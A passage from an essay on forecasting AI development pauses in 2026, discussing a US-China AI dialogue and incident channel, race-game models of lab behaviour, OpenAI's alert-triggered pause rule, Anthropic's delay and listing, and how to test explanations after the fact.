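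The US and China repeatedly announced a dialogue on AI. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch it in May, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. They agreed to it again in September, with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and planned a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. On 11 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue now existed and that the two countries were establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

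The track record suggested slow progress on something modest, which is what happened. Race games suggest the same. Two states in a prisoner's dilemma will each keep racing, but both still gain from a warning that prevents an accident from looking like an attack, as do two states in a trust dilemma. Because states in both games would benefit from the channel, it is poor evidence about whether either country would agree to slow down. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

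Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even this channel would first require each government to have a domestic system that obliges companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. A forecaster could forecast each step separately and get feedback long before anyone proposes a joint pause.

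Sinha uses Roussel and colleagues' model more ambitiously, to criticize Amodei's essay. He thinks the essay assumes the regime in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints, and he objects to its reliance on export controls to hold China back. He says that in the model, this regime ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when its chip supply falls. The model's formula supports him. If the winner takes everything and uncertainty is 0.1, raising the frontrunner's lead from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the severity of disaster at which the laggard would join a pause from 3.6 to 3.9. But the leader pauses in that regime, and the US government did not. Either its lead was too small or its fear of disaster was too weak for that regime, and nobody has measured either.

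### Who decides

The analysis so far has treated OpenAI, Anthropic and the United States as single players, each with one set of payoffs. Their conduct in 2026 often makes more sense as the work of several people with different powers.

At OpenAI, serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. Help Net Security reports that these teams are expected to pause the affected activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. A rule like this can cause a pause that no executive chose as a move against Anthropic. Suppose a safety team would stop a run with probability 30% and the board would independently stop it with probability 20%. The chance of a pause is 44% if either can stop the run alone and 6% if both must agree. A short pause usually needs only one group's consent, while a lasting one needs the consent of the board, the investors and most of the senior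 staff. This alone would make short pauses common and lasting ones rare, whatever the rival does.

Staff can also disagree in public. Kim reports that Jacob Coxon, a pre-training researcher who had worked at both companies, left Anthropic before his stock options vested and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. Martin adds that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, echoed Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. We don't know whether such people influenced the November delay. But those who had a say held a wide range of views, which a single number for how much "Anthropic" fears a disaster can't represent.

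The US government was no more consistent. In the spring the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation no American company had received before. In September the president signed an accord with Anthropic's chief executive, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Traders had quickly come to doubt that the government's hostility would do lasting damage. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that Polymarket's probability of Anthropic reaching a $500 billion valuation in 2026 fell from 90% to 76% after the designation, then rebounded to 83%. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its issue price, so the 83% forecast has a Brier score of 0.03.

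### Explaining a choice afterwards

A defender of the race game can say that incidents changed the payoffs. In this account, each lab did best by continuing before July, but pausing became the better choice after the attack on Hugging Face showed how dangerous the systems were.

If both labs in the game with the payoff of 5 lose *d* to the danger whenever either continues, a lab that thinks its rival is 40% likely to pause should pause only if *d* is more than 4, which is as much as a lab gains when both pause. Had OpenAI continued, the modeller could have said that *d* had risen to only 3, so the game fits either outcome when the modeller chooses *d* after the event.

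A changed payoff is a real explanation for a pause if something other than the pause shows the change, and if the change has consequences we can check. OpenAI's pause partly meets this test. The incidents were public and exposed particular weaknesses, and OpenAI stopped the activities those weaknesses affected until it had repaired them. It was the payoff from training in a leaky environment that fell. If OpenAI had come to think the race itself was far more dangerous, it would have had little reason to resume 11 days later while its rivals carried on.

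Anthropic's listing could be used to explain either a slowdown or the lack of one. Before the delay, commentators expected the listing to discourage a slowdown, because investors want growth. Afterward, one could just as well say that it encouraged the delay, because investors in a trillion-dollar company fear a disaster and the lawsuits that would follow. Both explanations are plausible, but someone who would have given whichever one matched the outcome hasn't explained the outcome.

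Rivals' responses to the delay offer a fairer test, if the modeller states her predictions before seeing them. If another leading lab delays a comparable run because Anthropic did, that supports the trust dilemma, and if all of them go ahead as planned, that supports the prisoner's dilemma. Either result would be weak evidence, since six weeks is short and rivals may doubt that the delay is real.

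Direct forecasts need the same discipline. No single event can prove a forecaster wrong if she gave a pause a 13% chance, because unlikely things happen. She can also argue that a two-week stop isn't a pause, or pick her comparison cases after the fact. OpenAI's pause in August looks surprising because labs had never paused all their large runs, but it looks routine if the comparison is with the many times labs had held things back for safety. The trader who complained on Kalshi deserves some credit for choosing the second comparison in January, seven months before the pause, though even he didn't attach a number to it.
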